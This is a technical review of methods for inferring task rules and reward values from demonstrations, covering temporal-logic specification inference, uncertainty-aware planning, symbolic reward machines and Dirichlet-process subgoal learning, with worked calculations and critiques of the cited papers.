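The forest prior added ordering rules that the task did not require. Even with all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula contained one such rule, which only four demonstrations broke. The rule required the fork to go down before the spoon.

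### Should four violations have been enough?

Ankit Shah and colleagues intended one violation to cancel four satisfying demonstrations. Whether the fork rule should then be kept depends on what this penalty applies to. The following calculation is not in the paper.

Suppose first that the penalty applies to each clause separately. The fork clause gains a factor of 2 from each of the 67 demonstrations that satisfy it and loses a factor of 2⁴ for each of the four that break it, which leaves a net factor of 2⁶⁷⁻¹⁶ = 2⁵¹ in its favour. On this reading, the rule would still be favoured with up to 14 violations in 71 demonstrations.

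In the printed likelihood, however, a violation penalises the whole formula. The true formula has 12 clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the stack. The largest possible formula has 37, because eight pieces form 28 pairs. If ε is a penalty on a logarithmic scale, a demonstration that breaks the fork rule gives the longer formula a weight of 2⁻¹⁴⁸, while the true formula gets 2¹². Each violation then favours the true formula by a factor of 2¹⁶⁰, so a single one would be enough to eliminate the fork rule.

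A third possibility is that the program used the printed value of ε as an ordinary number. With natural logarithms, 4 × log 2 × 37 is about 103. A violation then replaces the true formula's weight of 4,096 with 103, which penalises the fork rule by a factor of about 40.

| Reading of the penalty | Gain from 67 demonstrations | Cost of four violations | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per clause | 2⁶⁷ | 2¹⁶ | Keep the rule |
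| Whole formula, logarithmic ε | 2⁶⁷ | 2⁶⁴⁰ | Drop the rule |
| Whole formula, ε as a plain number | 2⁶⁷ | about 2²¹ | Keep the rule |

Only the logarithmic reading conflicts with the result, unless the random walk failed to reach the true formula. But under the plain-number reading, a short formula can oddly get more weight from a demonstration that breaks it than from one that satisfies it. In a task of this size, the weights for a six-clause formula would be 103 and 64, respectively.

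The figure of 67 may also overstate how consistently people put the fork down first. The clause is automatically true at a dinner that needs no fork, and at one where the fork goes down and the spoon never does. Clause counting treats those dinners as support for the rule, although they contain no evidence about the order.

### Judging air exercises

The third evaluation used a task with no known formula. The team simulated 24 air-combat training exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft: eight escorts, eight to attack ground defences and two to strike a target. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise had achieved three objectives. The learner received these judgements as labels, along with a set of propositions such as "the target has been hit" and "half the enemy aircraft are down".

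To measure how well the formulas judged new exercises, the team trained on 18 and tested on the other six, and repeated this until every exercise had been in a test set. Four recurrent neural networks, which process a recording step by step, did the same task. The scores are weighted F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for both labels into a number between 0 and 1:

| Objective | Specification inference, held-out | Recurrent networks, held-out | Specification inference, full dataset |
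|---|---|---|---|
| Gain air superiority | 0.674 | 0.533 | 0.959 |
| Destroy the target in time | 0.712 | 0.533 | 0.918 |
| Lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.877 | 0.481 | 0.959 |

The two columns for specification inference use the prior over sets of chains. The forest prior gave the same held-out scores except on the second objective, where it scored 0.676.

Only the held-out scores measure performance on new exercises. For the last column, the team fitted one formula per objective to all 24 exercises and scored it on the same exercises. The drop from 0.959 to 0.674 for air superiority suggests that much of the fit did not carry over to new exercises.

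The networks were also a weak comparison. All four variants had identical scores, and Ankit Shah and colleagues noticed that the networks tended to give every exercise the most common label. The scores are consistent with this, since a program that always gave the most common label would score 0.533 if 16 of the 24 exercises had that label, and 0.481 if 15 did. The held-out results therefore show that the inferred formulas beat a constant guess, but not how they would compare with a classifier that had learned something from 18 examples.

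One advantage of the formulas is that a person can read them and find the mistakes. For the third objective, the formula correctly required friendly losses to stay below 25 per cent. It also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75 per cent of the enemy. Neither is part of the objective, but both often happened in exercises that achieved it. For the second objective, the formula required every enemy aircraft to be destroyed, which Ankit Shah and colleagues considered unnecessary.

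### From a belief to a reward

A robot that has inferred 25 possible formulas for setting a table must still choose one way to set it. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Ankit Shah, Li and Julie Shah, 2019) offers four ways to score an execution α against a belief P(φ). In each, sat(α, φ) is 1 if α satisfies φ and −1 if it doesn't.

- The most-likely criterion uses only the most probable formula φ*, so the score is sat(α, φ*).
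- Maximum coverage adds up sat(α, φ) over all the formulas and ignores their probabilities.
- Minimum regret weights each formula by its probability: Σ P(φ) sat(α, φ).
- The chance-constrained criterion uses the same weighted sum but includes only the most probable formulas, adding them one by one until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk.

Minimum regret gives an execution α a score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the total probability of the formulas that α satisfies. Maximising the score therefore maximises the probability that the execution is acceptable. Ankit Shah and colleagues recommend minimum regret for beliefs inferred from demonstrations, and maximum coverage for formulas that come from different experts.

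The criteria can disagree sharply when no execution satisfies every formula. In one of their examples, two compatible formulas have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, and a third, with probability 0.8, conflicts with both. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two because it favours the larger number of formulas, while minimum regret satisfies the third.

Because the score depends on the whole execution, Ankit Shah and colleagues compile it into a reward machine by a process called progression. After every step, the program rewrites each formula as what the robot must still do to satisfy it, and the list of rewritten formulas is the machine's state. For example, "lay a bowl, but only after a plate" becomes "lay a bowl" once the plate is down.

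A small belief shows how this works. A strict formula, with probability 0.3, forbids the fork and requires a plate and then a bowl. A loose one, with probability 0.7, forbids the fork and requires only a bowl. Under minimum regret the possible endings have these rewards:

| What the robot does | Strict formula | Loose formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | Satisfied | Satisfied | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |
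| Bowl without the plate | Broken | Satisfied | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Fork | Broken | Broken | −1 |

The strict formula has four possible stages and the loose one has three, but only five of the 12 combinations can occur, because no execution can satisfy the strict formula and break the loose one. The program finds these five by starting from the initial state and following every possible step. In the worst case, the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of formulas.

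The team then trained the robot by reinforcement learning on the combined states of the machine and the table. They sped up learning by using each move several times. Because the machine's response to any event is known, the program can work out what the same move would have resulted in at every other stage of the task and update those values too.

### Caution and variety at the table

The team tested the criteria on the eight-piece dinner table, using the 25-formula belief inferred from 30 demonstrations because it was the most uncertain. With minimum regret, the machine had 3,025 states, which gave 774,400 combined states when paired with the 256 arrangements of the table. The robot learned in a simulation where each placement succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Each policy then ran 20 times on a real robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

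| Criterion | Formulas used | Successes on the robot | Simulated runs with a violation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 20 of 20 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 20 of 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 20 of 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 12 of 20 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, and the robot that followed it failed about half the time. Random choice would produce that failure rate if the formula left the order of only one pair open. A robot using minimum regret avoided the mistake because other formulas in the belief contained the missing rule, and obeying it violated none of the remaining formulas.

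The same caution makes the robot obey unnecessary rules whenever it can. There are 6,720 correct orders for the eight pieces, and the minimum-regret policy used fewer than a third of them in 20,000 runs. The chance-constrained policies used more than twice as many with very few extra violations, and with δ = 0.1 the machine needed only 449 states. Under all of the criteria, the robot can still break a true rule that is missing from every formula in the belief.

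### Asking about a doubtful execution

A robot can find out whether a rule is unnecessary by breaking it and asking whether the result is acceptable. In the interactive method of Ankit Shah, Wadhwania and Julie Shah, the robot chooses the execution whose probability of being acceptable is closest to one half. That probability is (1 + R)/2, where R is the minimum-regret reward, so the robot looks for the execution that ends with the reward closest to zero.

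In the plate-and-bowl example, the rewards are 1, 0.4 and −1. The robot therefore lays the bowl without the plate, which has a 70 per cent chance of being acceptable. Either answer helps to distinguish between the two formulas. Laying the plate first or putting down the fork would not help, because both formulas give the same result for each action. To plan the query, the program gives the chosen ending a reward of 1, the states on the way to it 0 and all other states −1.

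The team compared three ways of teaching in the navigation task, with 200 random specifications for each number of queries from one to six. Each learner began with two demonstrations. One then chose its queries, another queried random executions, and the third received more demonstrations. The learner that chose its queries came closest to the true formula, and its lead grew with the number of executions.

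The learner that saw only demonstrations became about as certain as the one that chose its queries, but inferred less accurate formulas. The team suggests that several identical demonstrations led it to a formula with too many rules. Clause counting would have this effect.

In a user study, 27 people taught a real robot to set a table, 15 in person and 12 by remote control. Each gave two demonstrations and answered three queries, and the robot then set the table three times. Twenty-one participants taught it to lay a dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order, with a fork and knife at any point. The other six taught it to lay the plate and then the bowl, with the cutlery optional and the small plate forbidden.

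The robot made no mistakes in any test run, but its most probable formula was exactly right for only 14 of the 21 participants on the first task and two of the six on the second. A cautious robot can set the table correctly while following an unnecessary rule, so error-free runs do not show that it learned the right rules. The median similarity between the robot's belief and the true rules was 0.83, and the paper's introduction gives an average of 0.86. Every participant used the query method, so the study does not show how much better the queries worked than further demonstrations from the same people would have. The experimenters had also told the participants which rules to teach.

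### Detours as evidence

A single demonstration can be evidence for a rule if following the rule took extra effort. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator keeps some quantity, such as path length, close to the minimum that the rules allow. If a candidate formula would have permitted a path with a much lower value, the demonstrator should have taken that path, so the candidate must be missing a rule.

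Their program proposes a short formula that the demonstrations satisfy, then searches for a path that also satisfies it but scores better than the demonstrations. If it finds one, it records that the true formula must reject that path and proposes another formula. If no formula of that size works, it allows a larger one. The program can also learn where the relevant regions are, using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which a locally optimal path must satisfy.

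In one test, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. In the first floor plan, the most efficient route to the goal passed the coffee machine anyway, so the program did not learn that this order was required. In a second floor plan, the demonstrator had to double back to reach the coffee machine before the goal. With both demonstrations, the program recovered the full order.

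The program also taught a robot arm to prepare a drink from two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. Its first formula allowed the arm to visit the tap and the cup in either order, but lower-cost counterexamples ruled that out. Both demonstrations passed through an irrelevant region, but the final formula omitted it because passing through it had not increased the cost. Clause counting lacks this safeguard, so if "visit the region" had been among its candidate subtasks, each demonstration would have doubled the odds for it.

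In exchange, Chou and colleagues need a model of how the robot moves and a cost function that is known or has only a few unknown weights. Their program returns a single formula with no measure of confidence. They must also allow for inefficient demonstrations. For the arm, they assumed that demonstrations might cost up to 70 per cent more than necessary, so a counterexample had to cost less than 1/1.7, or about 59 per cent, of the demonstration's cost. If the fork and spoon lie side by side, laying them in either order costs the same, so even a perfectly efficient demonstrator would leave no evidence of a rule about their order.

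### Rules from text and from answers

Much recent work obtains temporal formulas from natural language. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines compact language models with symbolic reasoning to write LTL specifications, and *Extracting Formal Specifications from Documents Using LLMs for Automated Testing* (2025) uses language models to extract formulas from existing documents. Earlier translators cover cooking recipes, smart homes and traffic rules. These methods work only if someone has put the rule into words, whereas a demonstration can show a rule that nobody thought to mention.

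*What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) surveys work on learning from executions. Fahim and colleagues report that when recordings contain errors, their method recovers formulas closer to the true ones than earlier learners do.

Roy and Huang's program learns from a teacher's labels of executions and can also use the teacher's answers to plain-language questions about what is wrong, such as whether something required is missing. In their delivery-robot example, the teacher replies that a delivery should follow each pickup. The program then searches formulas with that property first and finds the full rule after 16 labels instead of 20.

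In tests with a simulated teacher, the program identified all 36 target formulas when it compared all the remaining candidates. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 queries when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 in environments that ruled some sequences out. Correct hints reduced the number of queries by up to 16 per cent. Incorrect hints never prevented the program from finding the formula when it used hints only to decide which candidates to try first.

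## How are reward values learned when a person supplies the task's stages?

A temporal formula does not specify how much each stage of a task is worth, but a robot that learns by trial and error often needs those values to guide it before it first succeeds. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022), a person draws the stages of the task and leaves the reward values blank, and a program infers the values from demonstrations.

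### Stages, conditions and holes

The main example is KeyCorridor, a puzzle from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing reinforcement learning. The agent has to search several rooms for a key, unlock the one locked door, drop the key and pick up a target object. It can carry only one thing at a time. It sees at most the 7 × 7 squares in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view. The environment gives a reward only for picking up the target.

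Zhou and Li describe the task with a symbolic reward machine that has three working stages: before finding the key, before unlocking the door, and after unlocking it. Each transition has a condition and a reward. If the history meets the condition, the machine assigns the reward to the latest step and makes the transition. If the history meets none of the conditions, the machine stays in its current stage and assigns a constant reward, normally 0.

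An ordinary reward machine allows only propositions about the current step and fixed rewards. A symbolic one can also use conditions and rewards that depend on the whole history, such as the number of doors the agent has opened so far. Its rewards and conditions can contain unknown numbers, called holes. The KeyCorridor machine has eight holes, and the designer can limit them with constraints:

| Hole | Event | Sign | Relation to other holes |
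|---|---|---|---|
| ?₁ | Picking up the target | ≥ 0 | At least as large as every other hole |
| ?₂ | Finding the key | ≥ 0 | |
| ?₃ | Dropping the key after unlocking the door | ≥ 0 | |
| ?₄ | Unlocking the door | ≥ 0 | |
| ?₅ | Opening a door | ≥ 0 | ?₅ − ?₈ ≤ ?₂ |
| ?₆ | Dropping the key before using it | ≤ 0 | ?₂ + ?₆ ≤ 0 |
| ?₇ | Picking up the key again after using it | ≤ 0 | ?₃ + ?₇ ≤ 0 |
| ?₈ | A pointless move, such as closing a door | ≤ 0 | |

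The constraint ?₂ + ?₆ ≤ 0 means that the penalty for dropping an unused key is at least as large as the reward for picking it up. Without this constraint, an agent might get more reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key than by finishing the task.

### Eleven doors or one goal

Suppose an agent received a reward of 0.1 each time it opened a door, no penalty for closing one, and a reward of 1 for reaching the target, which ends the task. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhou and Li used in training, opening a door on every second step forever would give a discounted return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5. Reaching the target would give at most 1, so the best policy would be to open and close the door forever.

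This example is hypothetical. Zhou and Li first set the values by hand. They gave a reward of 1 for the target, 0.5 for unlocking the door and 0.1 for dropping the key, and a penalty of 0.1 for closing the door, which cancels the gain from opening it. But an agent trained with these values and an ordinary reward machine made no progress in five million steps. Adding counters to the machine helped, as did changing two of the eight values, but the values inferred from demonstrations worked best.

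The counter limits how much the agent can earn from doors. Let n be the number of times it has opened a door before finding the key. Another opening pays ?₅ only if

n × (?₈ − ?₅) + ?₂ > 0.

In the hypothetical case, ?₅ is 0.1 and ?₈ is 0. If finding the key is worth 0.5, the condition holds only while n is below 5. Assuming that n includes the current opening, the first four openings pay 0.4 between them and later ones pay nothing. When the agent picks up the key, the machine pays 0.5 minus whatever the doors have already paid, here 0.1. The agent has therefore collected 0.5 by the time it holds the key, whether it opened one door or forty. (The printed formula subtracts multiples of ?₃ at this point, but the explanation beside it shows that ?₅ is meant.)

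Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a finite machine cannot count without limit, but once the values are known, the count has no effect beyond a fixed number. An ordinary reward machine could then do the same job with an extra state for each rewarded opening, though the designer would have to know the values to know how many states to include.

Counters can also limit penalties. In DoorKey, a simpler task with one key and one door, the machine stops penalising the agent for closing the door once the total penalty would exceed the reward for unlocking it. Otherwise, an inexperienced agent might learn to avoid the door.

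### Turning demonstrations into values

The program learns by comparing the expert's recordings with those of an agent in training. A neural network f assigns a reward to each step, and a discriminator turns this reward into a probability that the step came from the expert:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π_A(a | s)),

where π_A(a | s) is the agent's probability of taking action a in state s. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.2 and exp f is 0.8, the discriminator gives a probability of 0.8 that the step is the expert's. Training raises this figure for the expert's steps and lowers it for the agent's.

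Zhou and Li could not directly replace f with the reward machine. A tiny change to a hole can switch a condition on or off, so the machine's output jumps and has no usable derivative. The machine also needs the whole history, whereas neural networks usually train on shuffled batches of single steps.

The method treats the reward at each step as a hidden quantity, equal to the machine's output plus random noise from a normal distribution with variance 1. It adds the same kind of noise to the network's output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then (f − l)² / 2, where f is the network's reward for the step and l is the machine's. If f is 1 and l is 0.4, for example, the divergence is 0.18. Filling in the holes thus becomes a regression problem of finding the values that bring the machine's rewards as close as possible to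 the network's.

This form requires a separate noise value for each step. Zhou and Li write that they add the same value to every reward in a recording, but that would make the divergence infinite unless the two reward sequences differed only by a constant. The squared error is still a sensible measure of fit, so the mistake affects the derivation more than the method.

To search for the values, the program keeps a Gaussian distribution over the holes, with a mean and a variance for each. Training repeats five steps:

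1. The current agent produces a batch of recordings.
2. The machine, filled in with the mean of the Gaussian, rewards those recordings, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the agent's policy.
3. The program draws 16 sets of hole values from the Gaussian.
4. It trains the network to tell the expert's steps from the agent's while staying close to the machine's rewards.
5. It moves the Gaussian towards the sets of values that match the network best, with a heavy penalty if the mean breaks a constraint.

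The fifth step uses only the error of each of the 16 candidates, so it doesn't require the derivative of the machine. The program saves time by running the slow parts of the machine, such as the counters, once per recording and inserting the candidate values afterwards.

#### What the values measure

Zhou and Li show that, at the ideal end point of training, the agent behaves exactly like the expert and f(s, a) equals log π_E(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a. The following example, which is not in the paper, shows what this would mean for the holes.

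Suppose the expert always picks up the target when she reaches it, so the log probability of that action is 0. At an ordinary step she chooses evenly between two equally good moves, so each has a log probability of log ½, or about −0.69. The program accounts for a constant reward at ordinary steps, so it estimates the value of picking up the target as the difference, about 0.69. If each ordinary step had only one sensible move, the estimate would be about 0, even though she would want the target just as much.

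At that point, the values would reflect how predictable the expert is at each event relative to the rest of the task. In practice, training may stop well before then, and the constraints also affect the learned values. But the example is a reason not to assume that the expert values an event with a learned value of 0.5 half as much as one with a value of 1.

### In what sense is this hierarchical Bayes?

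The model has three layers. The hole values determine the machine's rewards, the noisy hidden rewards vary around those, and the labels "expert" and "agent" depend on the hidden rewards. This makes the model hierarchical in the statistical sense, although it does not describe a population like the ten hosts. The task also has stages, which the person supplies.

The prior treats all hole values that satisfy the constraints as equally likely. Ideally the program would compute the posterior over hole values given the labels. It approximates the posterior with the Gaussian q instead, by maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

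ELBO(q) = E_q[log P(labels | l)] − KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is the average fit of the machines l that q generates, and the second measures how far q is from the prior p. The paper's main text mistakenly prints a plus sign before the KL term. With a plus, the objective would increase as q moved away from the prior, which here means breaking the constraints. The appendix starts with the same plus but has the correct minus in its next line. The printed update rules also add the gradients of two losses where they should subtract them, unless the symbols stand for the negative losses, as they do at the end of the appendix.

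In practice the program departs further from this bound, because a Gaussian gives some probability to forbidden values, which makes its KL divergence from the prior infinite. Zhou and Li replace the divergence with a penalty on the mean and a small bonus for keeping the distribution spread out.

As a result, the width of the Gaussian is a poor measure of how certain the values are. If a hole enters each recording's reward once, then with the printed bonus weight of 0.01 the program minimises σ²/2 − 0.01 log σ, where σ is the standard deviation, and the minimum is at σ = 0.1. The error is an average over recordings, so this minimum is the same for one demonstration as for ten, whereas a true posterior would narrow with more evidence.

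Zhou and Li's method searches with a Gaussian distribution, but the agent trains only on the most likely machine, the one at the mean, and never uses the uncertainty. By contrast, Ankit Shah and colleagues' minimum-regret robot weighs all 25 of its candidate formulas.

### Tests in small and large mazes

Zhou and Li tested the method on DoorKey, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. In ObstructedMaze, some doors are locked, a ball blocks each locked door, and the keys are in boxes. They used ten demonstrations for each task and measured success by average return, which is the environment's own reward for finishing and is at most 1.

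In the small version of every task, their agents reached higher returns in fewer steps than agents that received only the environment's reward, including those trained with AGAC, an algorithm designed to encourage exploration. GAIL and GAN-GCL, which learn neural rewards from demonstrations, scored close to zero on all three tasks.

Zhou and Li then fixed the learned values and used the machines to train new agents in larger mazes. They also varied the ingredients of the method:

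| Test | DoorKey | KeyCorridor | ObstructedMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a larger maze | 8 × 8 to 16 × 16, successful | 7 × 7 to 10 × 10 and 16 × 16, successful | Two rooms to nine, successful with one of three machines chosen for the test |
| One demonstration instead of ten | Still reached a return of 0.8, about as fast | Still reached 0.8, about as fast | Still reached 0.7, about as fast |
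| Random values that satisfy the constraints, in a larger maze | Some success, but much less than with learned values | No success | Not reported |
| No constraints | Successful, but slower | Failed | Failed |
| Constraints on signs only | Not reported | Similar return, in fewer steps | Similar return |

The test with random values is the best evidence that the demonstrations contribute something, because both groups of agents had the same stages, counters and constraints. However, the test was small, with three random settings per task.

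The baselines, GAIL and GAN-GCL, had the demonstrations but not the machine, so their failure shows how much a person's knowledge of the task helps, not how well the reward values were inferred. The designer supplied considerable knowledge by choosing which events count, writing the counters and setting constraints on which rewards should exceed others. Without those constraints, ten demonstrations were not enough for the two harder tasks.

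The constraints can also be too strict. Removing the constraints on how holes relate to each other, and keeping only those on their signs, made learning faster in KeyCorridor. Zhou and Li suggest that the full set of constraints had ruled out some good values.

#### The best machine in the small maze

Zhou and Li designed three machines for ObstructedMaze, the first of which had a hindsight rule. Whenever the agent unlocked a door, the machine revised the rewards for the steps since the last unlocking. It cancelled the rewards it had already given and instead rewarded the steps that had led to the unlocking, such as opening the box that held the right key or moving the ball out of the way. This goes beyond their formal definition, in which the machine rewards only the latest step.

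The machine with the hindsight rule gave the best results in the two-room maze where the program learned the values, but both of the others did better in the nine-room maze. Zhou and Li think the rule left too few rewards for an agent to learn from in a large maze.

The main transfer result used the second machine, but someone who had seen only the small maze would have picked the first. The result therefore shows that a learned machine can transfer, but not that a designer could tell in advance which one would.

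### Does the method recover what the expert wanted?

The paper attributes the demonstrations to a "human expert", and Zhou and Li (2022) call them "human demonstrations" in their conference talk slides. Neither the paper nor the slides identify the expert or explain how the recordings were made, so it is unclear whether one person or several played the games, or how well they played.

This hardly matters for the main claim, that the machines train agents efficiently. It would matter for a claim about the expert's objective, but the experiments do not test one. They measure whether an agent finishes the task, which many different sets of reward values can lead it to do. A direct test would simulate an expert who follows a machine with known reward values, then check whether the program recovers them.

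The formal problem statement doesn't help here, because setting every hole to zero satisfies it. It requires hole values that satisfy the constraints and give the expert's recordings an average total reward at least as high as any other policy would get. When every hole is zero, all the inequalities in the KeyCorridor table hold and every policy earns a total of zero. Ng and Russell found the same useless solution for ordinary IRL. The program normally avoids it because it fits the machine to the neural network's rewards, which the problem statement doesn't require.

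In the appendix's comparison for the larger KeyCorridor maze, the agent with learned values needed about as many steps as one that received only the environment's reward, although the main text reports significantly fewer steps in the larger mazes.

### The earlier version: reward programs

Many of these ideas come from an earlier paper, *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), in which the designer writes the reward as a short program with holes instead of drawing a machine. The programs already contained counters, constraints and a hindsight rule, and the three tasks were the same.

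The main difference is in how the holes get their values. In the earlier method, a candidate program l defines a probability for every possible recording τ:

P(τ | l) ∝ P(τ) exp(l(τ)),

where l(τ) is the total reward the program gives the recording and P(τ) is how likely the environment's own chance events make it. All else equal, an extra point of reward makes a recording e, or about 2.7, times as likely. The learner searches for a program whose recordings even a well-trained discriminator would mistake for the expert's. The 2022 method instead fits the machine's rewards to the network's, step by step.

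The earlier problem statement is also stricter, because it requires P(τ | l) to match the expert's distribution over recordings. If a program assigns zero reward to everything, P(τ | l) depends only on the environment's randomness, so the program fails unless the expert acts at random. However, there may be no exact solution, since a simple program may be unable to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Zhou and Li acknowledge this and have the learner look for the closest match.

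The experiments mostly agree, with a few differences:

| Test | Reward programs (2021) | Symbolic reward machines (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest demonstrations for ObstructedMaze | Performance fell sharply below six | One was enough for a return of 0.7 |
| Random values in a larger KeyCorridor maze | Slower than the environment's reward alone | No success |
| Signs-only constraints in KeyCorridor | Less stable than the full constraints | Faster than the full constraints |

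The first row suggests that the new inference method made better use of the demonstrations, although the two papers do not report a controlled comparison. The last row does not show whether specifying how the rewards relate to each other is worth the designer's effort.

### Machines written by language models

Zhou and Li said the main thing to reduce was the effort of designing the machine. Since 2025, several groups have used language models to do the design.

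Translating a clear instruction into a reward machine is now fairly reliable. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) asked Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to write machines for 12 tasks, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle". The model first chose the propositions and then wrote the machine. In 114 of 120 runs, the model's machine was equivalent to one an expert had written, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 were equivalent. The instructions already gave the order of the steps, though, so the test measures translation more than the ability to understand an unfamiliar task.

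The machine also needs a labelling function to detect its propositions. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses machines for similar tasks and, according to Parac and Ardon, learns this function from recordings that people have labelled. Parac and Ardon instead use a model that can interpret images to do the labelling. Because this model makes mistakes, their program keeps a probability for each possible stage of the task. A false sighting of an open drawer then does little harm if the drawer has to be unlocked before it can open.

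This raised the success rate of a robot arm opening a drawer and a window to 98 per cent, from 59 per cent when the program treated every label as correct. When the arm had to close and lock them, it succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when it had perfect labels. For these policy tests, Parac and Ardon used the expert's machines, not the ones the language model wrote. They also note that their machines cannot express tasks that require counting, which Zhou and Li's counters allow.

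In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) found that reward values are a harder problem for language models on some of the same puzzles. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the whole machine, including the rewards and the code that detects events. A second copy of the model criticised each draft, and a person could step in. Agents trained with these machines solved DoorKey, KeyCorridor and other tasks on which the baselines largely failed.

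For DoorKey, the person only had to check the result. For KeyCorridor, the first machine gave too few rewards for an agent to learn from, so the person advised the model to add intermediate ones, such as for crossing a door or entering a new room. In a set of robot-arm tasks, the machine rewarded the right events but in the wrong amounts. The arm learned to grasp an object without then moving it anywhere, so a person rescaled the rewards.

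Creus Castanver and colleagues also give a condition for avoiding traps like the eleven door openings. No loop in the machine may have a positive total reward, and the final reward must exceed anything the agent can collect without finishing. In one of their machines, the reward is 0.1 for picking up a key and -0.1 for losing it, so repeating the two gains nothing. They argue in a proof sketch that under these conditions the best policy for the machine is also best for the original task. The condition rules out harmful values but does not identify the most useful ones. Zhou and Li's random settings show how much values can differ in usefulness even when they all satisfy the designer's constraints.

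These language-model methods take the objective from a description rather than from demonstrations. An exception is L\*LM, a 2025 method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. According to Creus Castanver and colleagues, it recovers the task's structure by combining expert demonstrations with a language model that answers questions about which sequences of events the task accepts. Zhou and Li's program could in principle take a machine with this structure and infer its reward values from the same demonstrations, but neither Creus Castanver and colleagues nor Parac and Ardon tried such a combination.

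## How are goals separated when nobody says how many there are?

Someone has to draw the stages of the task before Zhou and Li's program starts, and often nobody can. A recording of one evening may show a host pursuing several goals in turn, with nothing to mark where one ends and the next begins. Recordings from many hosts may mix people who want different things, with no labels to show who wants what. In either case the observer has to sort the behaviour into groups and infer a reward function for each, without knowing how many groups there are.

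The observer needs a prior that allows observations to be split into any number of groups but favours a small number. If all the observations are in one group, a single reward function has to explain conflicting behaviour, but if every observation has its own group, there is almost no data for learning each reward function.

### The Chinese restaurant process

The standard choice is a Dirichlet process prior, which Michini and How explain through the Chinese restaurant process. Customers arrive one at a time at a restaurant with unlimited tables, and each either joins an occupied table or takes an empty one. If n customers are already in the restaurant and n_k of them sit at table k, the next customer joins table k with probability n_k / (n + α) and starts a new table with probability α / (n + α), where α is a constant called the concentration.

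In IRL, the customers stand for pieces of behaviour and the tables for groups, each with its own reward function. Suppose an observer has sorted ten evenings into a group of six and a group of four, and α is 1. Before she sees what happened on the eleventh evening, it has a probability of 6/11 of belonging to the group of six, 4/11 of belonging to the group of four, and 1/11 of starting a new group.

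She then multiplies each of these by the probability of the behaviour under that group's reward function. For a new group, she averages over all the reward functions that the prior allows. With some invented likelihoods, the calculation looks like this:

| Group | Prior | Probability of the behaviour | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six evenings | 6/11 | 0.05 | 22% |
| Four evenings | 4/11 | 0.20 | 59% |
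| New group | 1/11 | 0.25 | 19% |

The new group explains the evening best, but its small prior puts it last.

Because new observations tend to join large groups, the number of groups grows slowly. With α = 1, the expected number is 2.9 after ten observations, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. The modeller chooses α instead of specifying the number of groups, and a larger α produces more groups.

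Programs usually search the possible groupings by Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that changes one unknown at a time. The program takes one observation out of its group and reassigns it with probabilities like those in the table. After doing this for every observation, it redraws each group's reward function given the group's current members, then repeats both steps.

### Subgoals within one recording

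Michini and How group single actions. Each group has a subgoal, which is one state with a positive reward while every other state has a reward of zero. In their model, the demonstrator assigns each action to an existing subgoal or a new one by the restaurant rule, and then chooses the action Boltzmann-rationally for that subgoal. The joint probability of the observed actions, the grouping z and the subgoals g is

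∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g_zᵢ) × P(z) × ∏ⱼ P(gⱼ),

where the first product runs over the actions and the last over the groups. (The printed rule for redrawing a subgoal adds up the probabilities of a group's actions, where this formula requires multiplying them.)

To save computation, Michini and How consider only states the demonstrator visited as possible subgoals. They assume she reaches each subgoal eventually, though not necessarily by the best route. The program can then solve one planning problem per visited state in advance, instead of a new one for every candidate reward. On a grid of 400 squares, this preparation took about 15 seconds, compared with about half a second for three other methods. Each iteration then took 0.2 seconds, while the other methods took between 1.2 and 3.3 seconds.

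The main result comes from a task in which a simulated agent left its starting square, visited three other places in turn and came back. Michini and How's method found all four subgoals. The three methods it was compared with, which included Abbeel and Ng's method and Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, look for a single reward function, and none of them settled on one that predicted the agent's actions. In another test, where the agent did have a single reward function, Michini and How's method predicted the actions about as well as the others did. The demonstrators in all the tests were programs that chose optimal actions, so the tests didn't include the detours and mistakes that people make.

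The program handles the circular route because it ignores the order of the actions. Michini and How regard this as an advantage, since the result does not depend on where a demonstration begins. But it also means the program returns a set of places with no rule for which comes next.

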